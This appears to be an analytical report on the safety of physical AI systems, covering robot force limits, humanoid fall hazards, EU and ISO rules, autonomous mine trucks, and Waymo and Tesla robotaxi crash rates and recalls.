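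The quantity μ is m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H), where m_R is the moving mass of the robot and m_H is the mass of the body part.

Suppose a robot arm with a moving mass of 15 kg hits a body part with an effective mass of 5 kg and a stiffness of 30,000 newtons per metre. Then μ is 3.75 kg, and at 1 m/s the peak force is about 335 newtons, roughly the weight of a 34 kg object. At a quarter of that speed, the force is a quarter as large. If the body part is already against a wall or a pole, it cannot move away, so μ rises to the robot's full 15 kg and the force doubles to about 670 newtons, even before the motors push any further. A force limit tested only in open space can therefore fail in the kind of spot the CDC described.

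The tool a robot holds also affects the risk. A force that is harmless across a palm can pierce skin at the tip of a screwdriver, so designers need limits on pressure as well as force. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people, used to contain both limits. According to Humanoid Liability, an anonymous website, the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, has absorbed that specification and replaced the term "cobot" with "collaborative applications". The new term is sensible because an arm that is safe carrying foam may be dangerous carrying sheet metal, so an assessor has to judge the whole task.

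### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The usual response to any fault in a fixed robot arm is to stop it and cut the power. Doing that to a robot that walks on two legs may make it fall over. Humanoids and four-legged robots need continuous active control to stay balanced, according to Novanta, a supplier helping to write the new standard for such machines.

A robot falling on someone can do more harm than a blow from its arm. If a 60 kg robot collapses and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, it releases about 470 joules, more than sixty times the energy of the 15 kg arm moving at 1 m/s. Not all of that energy would go into a person underneath, but a force limit on the arms doesn't reduce it. The safe distance is also larger, because a robot 1.7 m tall can land on someone standing 1.5 m away.

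A simple switch that works independently of the AI can stop a fixed arm, but cutting the power to a walking robot can make it fall. The alternative is to keep the power on while the robot crouches or sits down. That stop depends on the balance software, the joint sensors and the battery, any of which may have caused the emergency. Joints that fold slowly without power would make the stop less dependent on these parts. Otherwise, the dependable protection is to keep people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them.

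European law doesn't yet resolve this conflict. Under the Machinery Regulation, a normal stop must end with the power to the actuators cut off, but a machine must also be stable enough not to fall, and a power failure must not create a hazard. The Regulation permits an *operational stop*, in which the power stays on and the machine monitors that it remains stopped. It also allows for cases where the state of the art prevents a manufacturer from meeting every objective, but the design must then come as close as possible to meeting them. Manufacturers of humanoids may well need to rely on that clause.

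Existing technical standards also leave a gap here. ISO, the international standards body, explained in the proposal for a new standard that ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and their installation but not the risks from robots moving around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance actively, and the one for personal care robots doesn't cover factories. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap for industrial robots that, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". A committee was still reviewing the draft in June 2026. Novanta describes a three-year schedule that began in July 2025, which would suggest publication in mid-2028, but Humanoid Liability estimates 2027. The German standards body DIN lists a planned European version.

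The new standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A second part, not yet written, will cover the installation of robots for particular jobs.

### Humanoids at work

Current humanoid deployments are small. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Humanoid Deployment* (2026) reports that Toyota's Canadian subsidiary agreed in February 2026 to use seven of Agility Robotics' Digit humanoids at its plant in Woodstock, Ontario. The robots take containers off automated carts. According to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*, they still work apart from people and won't be used more widely until a version of Digit can operate safely near them. The tracker is a secondary source, so an assessor should check its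 description on the factory floor.

New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker* (2026) also lists Digits at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO and at Schaeffler's bearings plant in South Carolina. It says the Georgia robots had moved over 100,000 containers by November 2025, and that Digit was the first humanoid to pass an OSHA-recognised testing laboratory's field audit at a working site. IIoT World (2026) reports that in China, UBTECH has orders worth more than 800 million yuan for its Walker S2, and AGIBOT's G2 works on an electronics line with a 99.9% success rate. However, the orders don't show how many robots are in use, and the success rate measures completed tasks rather than safety.

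IIoT World reports that Digit robots have operated for over 65,000 hours across customers' sites. Even if nobody had been hurt in that time, an assessor could be 95% confident only that the injury rate was below about one in 22,000 hours, or one for every eleven years of full-time work. Hours worked behind a barrier are also weak evidence of how safe the robot would be without it.

The accident studies cannot fill this gap, because their most recent data end in 2022, before these deployments. Later injuries may also be hard to trace, since Layne could find robot deaths only through the wording of each accident description. As with chemical plants, the lack of published accidents is weak evidence of safety.

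The best-known safety complaint about humanoids is an unproven allegation by Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the US company Figure AI, who sued it in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports his claims that the company dismissed him days after he raised concerns with executives, and that it rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly. He says he warned that the robot was strong enough to fracture a human skull, while the company says it dismissed him for poor performance (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI's robot could 'fracture a human skull'*).

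The suit also appears in a database of AI incidents as the OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025). That entry has an AI-generated summary and is based on the allegations, so it should not count as a recorded injury. A robot strong enough to break a skull would not be unusual in industry, where accident reports already include head fractures. The important question in the lawsuit is whether Figure had adequate measures to protect people from that strength, and no court has yet examined the evidence.

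### Haul trucks in mines

Driverless mine trucks far outnumber working humanoids. The trucks are too heavy for any force limit to protect a person in front of them, so safety depends on keeping people out of their way or stopping the truck in time.

S&P Global (2023) reported nearly 1,600 autonomous haul trucks in surface mines in May 2023, 975 of them in Australia. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China. The later total includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment but may still have drivers. Growth has still been faster than expected. Mining Technology put the total at 3,832 in July 2025 and expected close to 5,000 by the end of 2030. One Chinese coal mine, Baishihu, had 420 of the trucks. If they share software, a single fault in it could cause all of them to fail.

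The fleet counts don't separate trucks that follow a surveyed route by fixed rules from those that use learned models to steer or detect obstacles.

They also lack matching counts of collisions or injuries. GlobalData lists fewer accidents among the benefits for miners, but its public summary gives no numbers. In *Milestone*, the manufacturer Caterpillar claims that its trucks have "safely traveled" nearly 200 million km. If there had been no deaths over that distance, the death rate would probably be below one in 67 million km. To interpret that limit, an assessor would need to know how many people were near the trucks and how often trucks with drivers kill someone in similar mines.

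Injuries can fall after a mine switches to autonomous trucks even if the trucks crash just as often, because there is no driver on board to be hurt. That benefits truck drivers, but it doesn't show that a surveyor on foot or the driver of a pickup is any safer. A useful record would list collisions separately from injuries and note whether each collision involved another autonomous truck, a vehicle with a driver, or a person on foot.

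The separation formula shows why mines need wide margins. A truck at 40 km/h covers 5.6 m in half a second. If it can slow by 2 m/s every second, it needs another 31 m to stop, or 62 m if mud halves its grip. An assessor should therefore find out who lowers the speed limit after rain, and whether the truck's software can override that limit.

Mines have an advantage over public roads because they can control who enters, but how well a particular mine does so has to be checked on site. The check should cover which vehicles may enter the trucks' area, whether the trucks can detect a vehicle or person that has no transmitter, and what happens when the radio link fails. As autonomy spreads from a few iron ore operations into quarries, coal mines and mixed fleets (Skillings, 2026), findings from one mine become less reliable for judging another.

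### European rules for learned safety functions

The Machinery Regulation treats a learned model that drives a robot differently from one that protects people from it. Its strictest list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machinery with such systems built in. Manufacturers must put these through a designated conformity assessment before sale. The list covers a learned system that decides when a robot must stop for a person, but not a learned model that only moves the arm behind a conventional fence. The meaning of "self-evolving" is open to dispute, however, because many models stop changing once training ends.

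Further duties concern the control system itself:

- The manufacturer must fix the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.
- A self-evolving machine designed for varying levels of autonomy must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
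- The machine must be able to record data on safety-related decisions by its software, and the data must remain available for a year. Records of safety software versions must remain available for five years.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

The requirement for a defined movement space suits a robot arm, because a separate device can enforce it, but is harder to apply to a humanoid meant to go wherever people go. The decision records could eventually show how many accidents involve learned control, although manufacturers must hand them over only when an authority makes a reasoned request.

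The EU's AI Act would also have imposed its duties for high-risk AI directly on machinery, but an amending regulation that the EU adopted in July 2026 changed this. As EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains, the technical requirements for AI in machinery will now come through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add them to that Regulation so that they apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management and monitoring after sale. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

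In *AI omnibus* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomes an end to double assessment and says this could save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in the first year. An article in Social Europe objects that the change takes AI that protects workers out of the direct scope of strict, legally binding rules. The German occupational safety body KAN notes that the amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, takes the more cautious view that lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, and that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

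That seems right. It means a manufacturer that sells a person-detector that uses machine learning in March 2027 will face the Machinery Regulation's assessment, limits and record-keeping, but the additional requirements modelled on the AI Act may not apply until August 2028.

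## Counting harm against a human baseline: robotaxis

Published records for factory robots and mine trucks rarely match injuries with the hours or miles in which they could have happened. Such a record does exist for driverless taxis, or *robotaxis*, at least for Waymo, a sister company of Google. US regulators collect crash reports, Waymo publishes its mileage, and police records show how often people crash in the same cities. The comparison comes down to a ratio:

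rate ratio = (robotaxi crashes ÷ robotaxi miles) ÷ (human crashes ÷ human miles)

A ratio of 0.2 means robotaxis have 80% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The hard part is making "crash" and "mile" mean the same thing for both.

### What US companies must report

The largest public record of robotaxi crashes comes from the Standing General Order, first issued in 2021 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Named manufacturers and operators must report a crash if an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The order also covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but need constant attention from the driver. For those, companies report a crash only if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

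The stated purpose of NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* is to find safety defects. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written account of the crash.

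NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed which crashes companies must report, effective 16 June 2025. They must still report, within five days, any crash in which someone dies or is taken to hospital, a vulnerable road user is struck, an airbag opens or a vehicle is towed. They now report a lesser crash only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated car was the only vehicle involved, or the automated car struck something. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, companies no longer have to report a crash in which another vehicle hits the automated car, does less than $1,000 of damage and causes no serious consequences.

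Such bumps are common, because robotaxis are often standing still when something hits them. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) says Waymo had reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County so far that year, and its car was stopped in 82 of them. It also reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Part of that fall may come from the amendment rather than better driving. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticises the amendment for dropping some reports and doing little about underreporting by companies.

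Counts of deaths, hospital cases and airbag deployments should be comparable before and after the change, but this is less certain for minor injuries. Waymo says companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, but the amended order appears to exempt a rear-end bump that causes little property damage and leaves a passenger with a sore neck that doesn't need hospital treatment.

### Waymo's figures through June 2026

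Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes per million miles with a *benchmark*, its estimate of the rate for human drivers in the same places.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
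| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo, or in the human driver's own car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

Waymo also reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the human baseline. Together with the percentage reduction, that implies about 3 recorded crashes, compared with 58 expected. The city figures are consistent with one serious crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere.

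The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The difference is smaller for rear-end crashes, at 88 compared with 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a car has limited ability to avoid being hit from behind.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

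Waymo's own researchers produce the comparison. They build the human side in five steps:

1. They take police-reported crashes and total miles driven from state records for the counties where Waymo operates.
2. They keep only passenger vehicles, and remove freeways.
3. They count every vehicle in a crash, whoever was at fault, and classify the crash by the worst injury to anyone involved.
4. They weight each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.
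5. For the "any reported injury" row only, they correct for crashes that people never report, which NHTSA puts at 32% of injury crashes.

The fourth step can change the answer a lot. As an invented example, suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. The city average is then 3. If a robotaxi service does 80% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5.2, the rate human drivers would average on the same mix of streets. Quartz described the human drivers as "traveling identical routes", which overstates how close the match is, because the method only matches areas.

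The correction for unreported crashes matters less. If it divides the police count by 0.68, removing it would lower the benchmark to about 2.56 and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 74%. The serious-injury and airbag benchmarks have no such correction, but some of those crashes probably go unreported too, which would make human drivers look safer than they are.

Waymo's driving differs from the human benchmark in other ways. People crash more often late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages. None of the cities has much snow. The benchmark also covers cars of all ages, while Waymo's are recent. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which it says was under peer review. Its cars had 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of models from 2018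 to 2021, so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is the right comparison for deciding whether robotaxis reduce harm on today's streets, but it sets a lower standard than an alert, sober driver would. The comparison excludes freeways, so it cannot support claims about driving at freeway speeds.

The total of only three serious crashes could be missing a few. When Waymo's own filing describes an injury as serious or fatal, the company asks for the police report and counts the crash if police recorded the injury that way. If no report arrives in time, Waymo marks the outcome as unknown instead of counting the crash.

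### The uncertainty around three crashes

Even with perfect records, a count of three might easily have been one or six by luck. If crashes happen independently at a steady average rate, the probability of exactly *k* crashes is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

where *m* is the average number to expect over that distance and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. A 95% confidence interval contains the values of *m* that fit reasonably well with the observed count. At its upper end, *m* = 8.77, three crashes or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. At its lower end, *m* = 0.62, three or more would happen only 2.5% of the time.

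Dividing by 271.3 million miles gives a range of about 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes per million miles. The benchmark is 0.21, so the data are compatible with a reduction of 85% to 99%. The large human sample adds almost no uncertainty.

The result is also hard to overturn. If three more serious crashes turned up among the unknown cases, bringing the total to six, the interval would still imply a reduction of at least 77%. Without those extra crashes, chance could plausibly explain the difference only if the benchmark were more than six times too high.

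The calculation assumes that crashes are independent, so the interval does not cover a failure that affects many cars at once, such as a bad software update. Waymo also pools results from all its past software versions, so the average may not describe the current one. Failures around school buses, floodwater and construction zones can be serious even when they add no injuries to the count.

### Peer review and outside checks

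An earlier version of Waymo's analysis passed peer review in 2025. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025. It found significantly lower crash rates than among human drivers for all three outcomes tested: any reported injury, airbag deployment, and suspected serious injury or worse. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% lower, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers. However, Kusano oversees safety data research at Waymo, and the company supplied the mileage, which peer reviewers could not necessarily check even if they could check the method.

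The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, has since done its own study with a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes off public roads, incidents that weren't really crashes, and crashes of cars under manual control, which left 736 cases. They read each written account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 cases, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no human driver.

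Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. That is 68% fewer (confidence interval 60% to 75%). They had 81% fewer crashes with injuries. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often, though the 40% reduction could be due to chance.

The reduction varied widely by city. It was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 3% higher. Waymo had just two such crashes in Austin, in about half a million miles, so that result means very little. The San Francisco figure probably understates the reduction, because Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo mostly drove in the denser city itself. Weighting by area would correct for this.

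The IIHS study is an independent analysis, but it relies on Waymo's published mileage and the companies' own accounts of crashes. Two of its authors had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist of good practice for such studies. IIHS released the study as a preprint in July 2026.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, so it does not need mileage data and can include every company that files reports. A language model sorted the written accounts into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. Turns across another vehicle's path and single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were struck, while human drivers did both equally often. The mix of crash types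 cannot show whether a fleet crashes more or less often overall, but these findings fit the reductions that Waymo and IIHS report.

Jang also gives a reason to be cautious about any study that relies on companies' accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other party. The model's classification, based on the companies' accounts, matched in only seven. Human readers may be less influenced by how the companies describe a crash, but they work from the same text.

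### Empty cars

Like a driverless mine truck, an empty robotaxi has nobody on board to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Among crashes with an empty car, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was on board. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers in the share of crashes that injure someone.

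Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. Its airbag deployment rates are also 82% to 95% below the benchmark, which is good evidence that empty seats are not the main reason for its lower injury rates.

Empty driving also matters for the choice of exposure measure. Someone who wants to cross town cares about the harm per useful mile, but the denominator includes empty miles too. If a robotaxi drove one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, its injury crash rate would be 1.34 per million passenger-carrying miles. That is a smaller advantage, but still 64% below the benchmark of 3.77. Teoh and colleagues add that robotaxis could cancel some of the benefit by increasing total traffic.

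### Errors that change the answer

The most common mistake is to judge risk from raw crash counts. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but it had also put many more cars on the road. Over 80% of the crashes reported there in 2026 caused no apparent injury. Without mileage figures, a rising count doesn't show whether risk rose, fell or stayed the same.

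A subtler mistake is to divide every federal filing by miles and compare the result with police statistics, because the filings include incidents that no ordinary driver would report. The IIHS sample contains 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human rate of 4.06. After the researchers removed those incidents, the Waymo rate was 68% below the human rate.

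Comparing a rate of crashes with a rate of crashed vehicles is also misleading. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts only its own cars and their miles, so the matching human figure is the number of vehicles in crashes per mile. In 2022, US police reports covered 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of 2.1 per million miles, which counts crashes rather than vehicles. Compared with a baseline of this kind, a robotaxi fleet that crashed exactly as often as people do would appear to crash almost 80% more often.

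Counts of people and counts of crashes are also easy to confuse. The Los Angeles Times wrote that Waymo had avoided injuries to 841 people, but the company's figure is 841 fewer crashes with an injury, and one crash may injure several people.

National averages hide differences between places. Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Applying the Phoenix figure everywhere would cut the expected number of serious crashes from 58 to 27. A national figure would also include rural roads and freeways, which Waymo's comparison does not cover.

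### Deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving its cars:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, at least five other vehicles and an empty Waymo were in a collision that killed one person and an animal. This was the first fatal crash to involve an autonomous vehicle without a safety driver.
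- In Arizona in 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo, landed in the road and died.
- In Dallas in August 2026, a car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

The newspaper concluded that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. That is a journalist's reading, not the finding of a crash investigation. Other companies' records are different. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian.

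If no death so far is attributable to Waymo's system, the formula for accident-free years at a chemical plant also gives the highest death rate that would fit the record. With miles in place of years, the chance of a clean record falls to 5% when the rate *r* times the distance *N* is about 3. The upper limit, with 95% confidence, is therefore

r = 3 ÷ N

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 271.3 million miles, it gives an upper limit of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the US rate at 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, so even a record of no deaths over this distance would barely distinguish Waymo from the national average.

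The two rates are not strictly comparable. Waymo's count of zero excludes deaths caused by others, while the US average includes every road death regardless of blame. The average also counts people killed rather than vehicles involved, and it covers trucks, motorcycles, freeways and country roads, whereas Waymo's miles come from city streets. The figure of 1.1 is an upper limit for Waymo, whose true rate could be far lower.

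A fairer test counts fatal crashes regardless of blame, for both human drivers and Waymo. Teoh and colleagues' data contain 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on surface streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. They were in two, if the crashes in San Francisco and Arizona were the only ones in that period and area. The confidence interval for a count of two runs from 0.2 to 7.2, which includes six. The record therefore suggests fewer deaths than with human drivers but doesn't establish it. If both the distance and the count doubled, to four crashes against 12 expected, the difference would be statistically significant.

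It is reasonable to count crashes in which Waymo was blameless, because a good driver avoids some collisions that others cause. In Waymo's own simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided 82% of the collisions when it took the role of the driver responding to someone else's mistake.

### Tesla

Outsiders cannot calculate even a basic crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that Waymo is the only company to publish its driverless mileage, so it is impossible to know how often the others' cars crash. Some of Tesla's cars have also carried a human monitor, who may prevent crashes that would otherwise appear in the record.

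By November 2026, federal files listed eight crashes of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, from its first two months of public rides in Austin. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026), relaying the news site Electrek, says that four happened in driverless operation. In one, the car drove into a water-filled pothole at up to 5 mph, and in another it drove over a raised concrete edge and a curb at up to 3 mph. A reversing vehicle hit the Cybercab in the third, and a pickup truck hit it in the fourth. None of the four injured anyone.

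The other four happened with a test driver on board and a driver-assistance system in use, one of them on a Philadelphia highway at 53 mph. Two caused minor injuries, and one of the injured people went to hospital. Tesla had the written accounts of all four withheld as confidential, so the public cannot tell what happened or who was at fault.

Adding the two groups together to get eight is misleading. A human driver was responsible for the car in the second group, and the reporting threshold for driver assistance is higher. The four supervised crashes should therefore each have involved a deployed airbag, a trip to hospital, a collision with a vulnerable road user or a death. A bump like the one in the pothole would probably not have been reported if a test driver had been supervising.

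UA.News also gives speeds for 43 reports on Tesla's robotaxis. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph. The low median doesn't set Tesla apart, since the automated car was stationary in 429 of the 736 crashes in the IIHS sample. Tesla's driverless rides take place mainly at low speeds in limited areas and avoid highways. With no speed above 29 mph, the reports provide little evidence of how the cars would perform on faster roads.

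Waymo's human benchmark for Austin is 0.17 serious crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, Tesla would have to drive nearly 18 million miles there without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the Los Angeles Times that the best systems have fewer collisions than human drivers, but that nobody can yet say the same of the industry as a whole.

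## Checking whether known faults get fixed: recalls and regulators' orders

In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from every freeway in the state, even though they have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. A crash rate averages over everything a fleet does, so it can stay low while every car makes the same mistake in one kind of situation. An assessor therefore has to track individual faults as well as the overall crash rate, and check whether each repair worked.

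### How a good average hides a repeated fault

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation because of a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Investigators judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

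Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 miles. Somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year would experience it about once in eight years. In a fleet with shared software, it appears

miles per week ÷ miles per appearance

times a week. That is 20 times at two million miles a week and 40 times at four million.

Those 40 appearances a week may not noticeably change the injury figures. At Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet driving four million miles a week has about 139 such crashes a year. If one in 1,000 appearances of the fault injures somebody, the fault adds about two crashes a year and raises the rate from 0.67 to 0.68, still far below the human benchmark of 3.77. But the fault also appears about 2,000 times in that year, which is more than enough for someone to find it if the appearances are being counted.

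Shared software makes repairs quick to install and, for common situations, quick to test. By the rule of three, 300,000 miles without a recurrence would show with 95% confidence that the fault now occurs less than once per 100,000 miles. This fleet covers that distance in about 13 hours. Showing that the repair had removed at least 90% of the problem would take three million miles without a recurrence, or just over five days of driving.

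Both figures hold only if the cars keep meeting the situation that triggers the fault and somebody notices every recurrence. Miles driven in July, when most schools are closed, don't show whether a fault involving school buses has been fixed. The number of encounters with stopped buses, flooded lanes or closed ramps is a better measure of exposure than miles driven.

The dates of a recall can also mislead. In the United States, a *recall* is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect, together with a remedy. Waymo owns its cars and can usually repair them with a software update, so it has been able to finish a repair before filing the recall. It has also filed a recall before it had a repair.

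### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo described its software fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on.

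The feature that moved the car was therefore old, but the predictions it used had changed. Gradual deployment had not exposed the problem before Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first event Waymo later traced to the fault happened on 22 September.

Staged releases in general can miss rare faults. If Waymo first gave an update to 5% of a fleet driving four million miles a week, those cars would cover 200,000 miles in a week. A fault that appears on average once in 100,000 miles would have an 86% chance of appearing that week, but one that appears once in a million miles would have only an 18% chance. Once the whole fleet had the update, the rarer fault would appear on average four times a week.

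Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company sent a correction to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 police citations for the behaviour, and it reported no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop running at times when children were boarding and leaving buses. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company had done so or planned to. Waymo declined to suspend service because it considered the software fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

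On 12 January 2026, after the November update, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children. A remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active, and it drove past with the stop arms still out. This sequence comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board. The recalled fault was different: the software wrongly determined that the car was in the way. The update may have removed that cause completely, but another cause exposed the children to the same hazard. A test of a repair therefore has to count every time a car passes a stopped school bus, whatever the cause.

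The NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus that morning, and people were driving five of them. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers make this mistake before it decided on the recall. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers is fair for judging total harm, but it is less relevant to whether the repair worked.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* (an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate) covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA wrote of "a large number of reported incidents", but the public version of its filing hides the total, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes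 the filing.

"Most" is hard to interpret without the total number of incidents and their dates. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete. Suppose NHTSA had found 40 incidents in those nine weeks and 60 in the next 27 weeks of school (these numbers are invented). Most incidents would have come after the repair, but the rate would have halved, from 4.4 a week to 2.2. If the fleet had also grown, the rate per mile would have fallen even further. The repair may therefore have reduced the problem, but NHTSA's finding shows that it did not end it.

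Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The 12 citations in the recall report fell within about seven weeks. At that pace, Waymo would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and NHTSA's announcement, so something probably did improve. But Waymo's wording suggests that citations continued for months after November 2025, and the police can cite only violations that an officer sees or a camera records. Monthly counts of violations, compared with the number of stopped buses the cars met, would show when the improvement came and how large it was.

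### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Nobody was hurt, according to The Next Web (2026). Waymo's recall for this fault covered 3,791 vehicles with two generations of its driving system, so replacing the older generation with the newer one would not have removed the fault.

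NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that, on the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The company did not have a software repair ready, and on 6 May it was still developing the final remedy.

A limit of this kind can take effect within hours, without relying on the faulty software to respond correctly to water. But somebody has to predict where the water will be, which is difficult in a flash flood. In May Waymo suspended service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

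The recall concerned only higher-speed roads, so some of the streets in May may have been outside it, but an assessor should still record them as the same hazard. The suspension was the stronger measure because a car out of service cannot drive into water, but it leaves open whether the software can decide correctly. An assessor should look for a later recall report that describes a final remedy, and then at how the cars perform in service during a storm season.

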